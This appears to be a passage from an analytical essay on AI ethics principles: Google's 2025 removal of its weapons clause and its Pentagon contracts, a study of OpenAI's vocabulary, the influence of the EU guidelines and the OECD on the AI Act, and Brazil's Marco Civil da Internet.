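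None of Google's exclusions covered lending. The general principle about avoiding unfair bias applied, and it had an effect because Google had assigned people to decide what it meant in particular cases. This supports the defence of general principles, though those people all worked for Google.

The weapons clause lasted until 4 February 2025, when Google's *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, replaced the old list with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They justified the update by citing AI's growth from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, the frameworks published by the G7 and individual democracies, and the global competition for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should win that competition, and they wanted companies and governments that share democratic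 values to build AI that "supports national security".

Google kept parts of the old exclusions, promising to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. It dropped the specific bans on weapons and surveillance, and its post did not mention the removal. The spread of AI explains why a company might revise its principles, but it is not in itself a reason to permit weapons. The argument about competition is more relevant, since someone who believes that democracies need AI for their defence can sincerely think the old clause was a mistake.

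Critics focused on the broken promise. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, objected that vague language had replaced the commitments. A letter published by Senator Markey's office also called the new wording vague, and pointed out that the post's closest acknowledgement of the deletion was a phrase about pursuing AI responsibly. Google could reply that it had never promised permanence. The company had added a caveat to a later version of the list, in its *AI Principles*: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

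Five months after the deletion, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage", with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In April 2026 Google extended its contract to classified work (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) describes the permitted use as "any lawful government purpose".

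Staff protested again, with nearly 600 signing a letter against the deal, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), but this time Google went ahead. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned in October over the company's military contracts. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a summary of BBC interviews, reports that the contract rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned, said that Google appeared to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles.

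That answer may well be true, because the principles no longer contain the clause that would have made it hard to give. Google (2026) wrote in its annual report that it had updated the principles the year before, but Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, recalls Hassabis insisting that they "haven't changed". Turner had campaigned against the deal inside the company and gives one side of the story.

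The history supports the critics of vagueness on one point. Google could have signed any of these contracts while keeping "be socially beneficial", because it could have argued that national defence benefits society. The weapons clause was specific enough to be embarrassing, and deleting it made headlines within a day, whereas a company that reinterprets a vague principle gives journalists nothing to report.

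But Google removed the bans even though they were clearly worded. Dotan recommends that organisations revise their principles periodically. Google did so, but published no account of whom it had consulted about the removal. A better process might have included six months' notice and a public hearing, giving staff and customers time to object, but Google could have deleted a commitment to those steps too.

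It is less certain that the deletion caused the contracts. OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its usage policies in January 2024, so by 2025 Google's rivals were free to take the work, and the incentives described earlier had become stronger. Fortune noted that some legal obligations on American AI companies had also just ended, including one to share test results that pointed to serious risks. Google might have signed the contracts even with the clause in place, arguing that a general-purpose model is not principally a weapon. The clause probably delayed Google's military work and narrowed it for a few years. Nobody outside the company can tell by how much, because Google has not published a list of the projects it refused.

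### What OpenAI's choice of words can show

Another way to study companies is to track how they talk about ethics. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025 and counted how often certain words appeared each year.

| Word, with its variants | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
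| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Safe, safety | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those contained it just once. The article with the most uses announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. Such words were more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

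OpenAI had hardly used the language of ethics, so it had little to abandon. Its use of the language of safety and risk grew, especially from 2023. Wilfley and colleagues think this matters because a leading developer's vocabulary influences which problems people take seriously and whose expertise counts. Describing a problem in terms of safety rather than justice suggests that it is a technical fault engineers can fix, not a dispute about who should have power.

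The counts are totals, so they also rise when the company publishes more. They also combine different meanings of a word. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions, and OpenAI was publishing a lot about that in 2017. The fall in uses of "policy", from 143 that year to only ten in 2020, was probably due to fewer uses of this technical sense, not declining interest in government.

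More importantly, a company can do ethics work under another name. If OpenAI tests a model for racial bias and files the result under "safety", the count for "ethics" stays at zero even though the model improves. OpenAI could also write "ethical" in every post without testing anything. Word counts are good evidence of how a company wants people to see its work, but the researchers would have to compare them with product decisions to learn anything about its conduct.

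### How two documents entered the law

Principles documents have had their most traceable influence through legislation. The introductory recitals of the EU's AI Act cite the expert group's 2019 guidelines and list their seven requirements as non-binding, but most of the seven have a counterpart among the Act's binding duties for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Nearest provision in the AI Act |
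|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, on human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, on data, with privacy left mainly to the GDPR |
| Transparency | Article 13, on information for those who use the system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of Article 10, on checking data for bias |
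| Societal and environmental well-being | Mainly Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Articles 9, 11, 12 and 17, on managing risk, documentation, record-keeping and quality control |

Legislators made some of the general phrases, such as "human oversight", much more exact. Under Article 14, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another bodily feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators were less definite about fairness. Providers must look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination, but the Act does not specify whether predictive values or false positive rates should be equal, so the court using the risk score would still have to decide. Well-being, the requirement that the experts added after their public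 consultation, became mostly voluntary for companies.

This overlap is strong evidence that the guidelines influenced the text, although some of these duties have other sources. EU product safety law already required manufacturers to assess risks and keep technical files, and the Act follows that law's structure closely. Legislators would probably have written similar articles on documentation even without the expert group.

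The OECD's influence is easier to see because it shows in the wording of legal texts. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating, the OECD revised the definition in its AI recommendation to cover a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The final Act uses almost the same phrases, and so does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Negotiators may have copied the definition readily because it did not commit them to a view of what is fair. In 2019, the G20 had also adopted principles drawn from the OECD's, but those remained non-binding.

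A law does not change conduct until developers respond to it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied how developers responded to the Act at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the governance officer. They turned the Act's articles into 14 requirements and asked the team to work out how to meet them. Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted, and some described what they already did. The developers gave priority to requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those that exist for verification as box-ticking.

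The company's products were not high-risk, so the team was preparing for rules that did not yet bind it, and the threat of a fine might have made the developers take the duties more seriously. The result still suggests a problem for enforcement, because regulators rely on the duties the developers valued least to check compliance with the rest. If a team keeps careless test records, for example, a regulator will find it harder to prove that a test never happened.

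### What became of the internet charters

The internet bills of rights that Yilma compares with AI principles appeared a decade or more earlier, so they give some idea of what happens to such documents over time. Most, like the Contract for the Web, attracted attention and then faded, though Brazil was the main exception.

In 2009 the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, whose members come from government, business, universities and civil society, published ten principles for the internet, including privacy, freedom of expression and network neutrality. They were about as general as the Dumfries House headings. The Ministry of Justice then began drafting a law with similar aims and let anyone comment on the text online. Congress passed it in 2014 as the Marco Civil da Internet. To protect neutrality, the law required network operators to treat all data equally, apart from limited technical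 and emergency exceptions. Its privacy protections included limits on who could see records of people's connections.

Italy followed a similar process, in which a commission of the Chamber of Deputies consulted the public for several months and published a Declaration of Internet Rights in 2015. The declaration is clearly written and covers many of the same topics as the Brazilian law. Parliament never enacted it, so an Italian whose internet provider slows down a rival's service has to rely on other laws.

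Two countries can't prove a general rule, and Brazil had a particular reason to legislate. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that American intelligence had spied on its president, the government made the bill a priority. But both countries consulted the public and produced respectable texts, so the drafting process doesn't explain why only one created duties that a court could enforce. The Brazilian law also kept changing after it passed. One of its central rules generally protected platforms from liability for users' posts until a court ordered removal. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that this rule was partly unconstitutional because it gave people too little protection. The judges had to publish their reasons, and the platforms could not reverse the ruling themselves.
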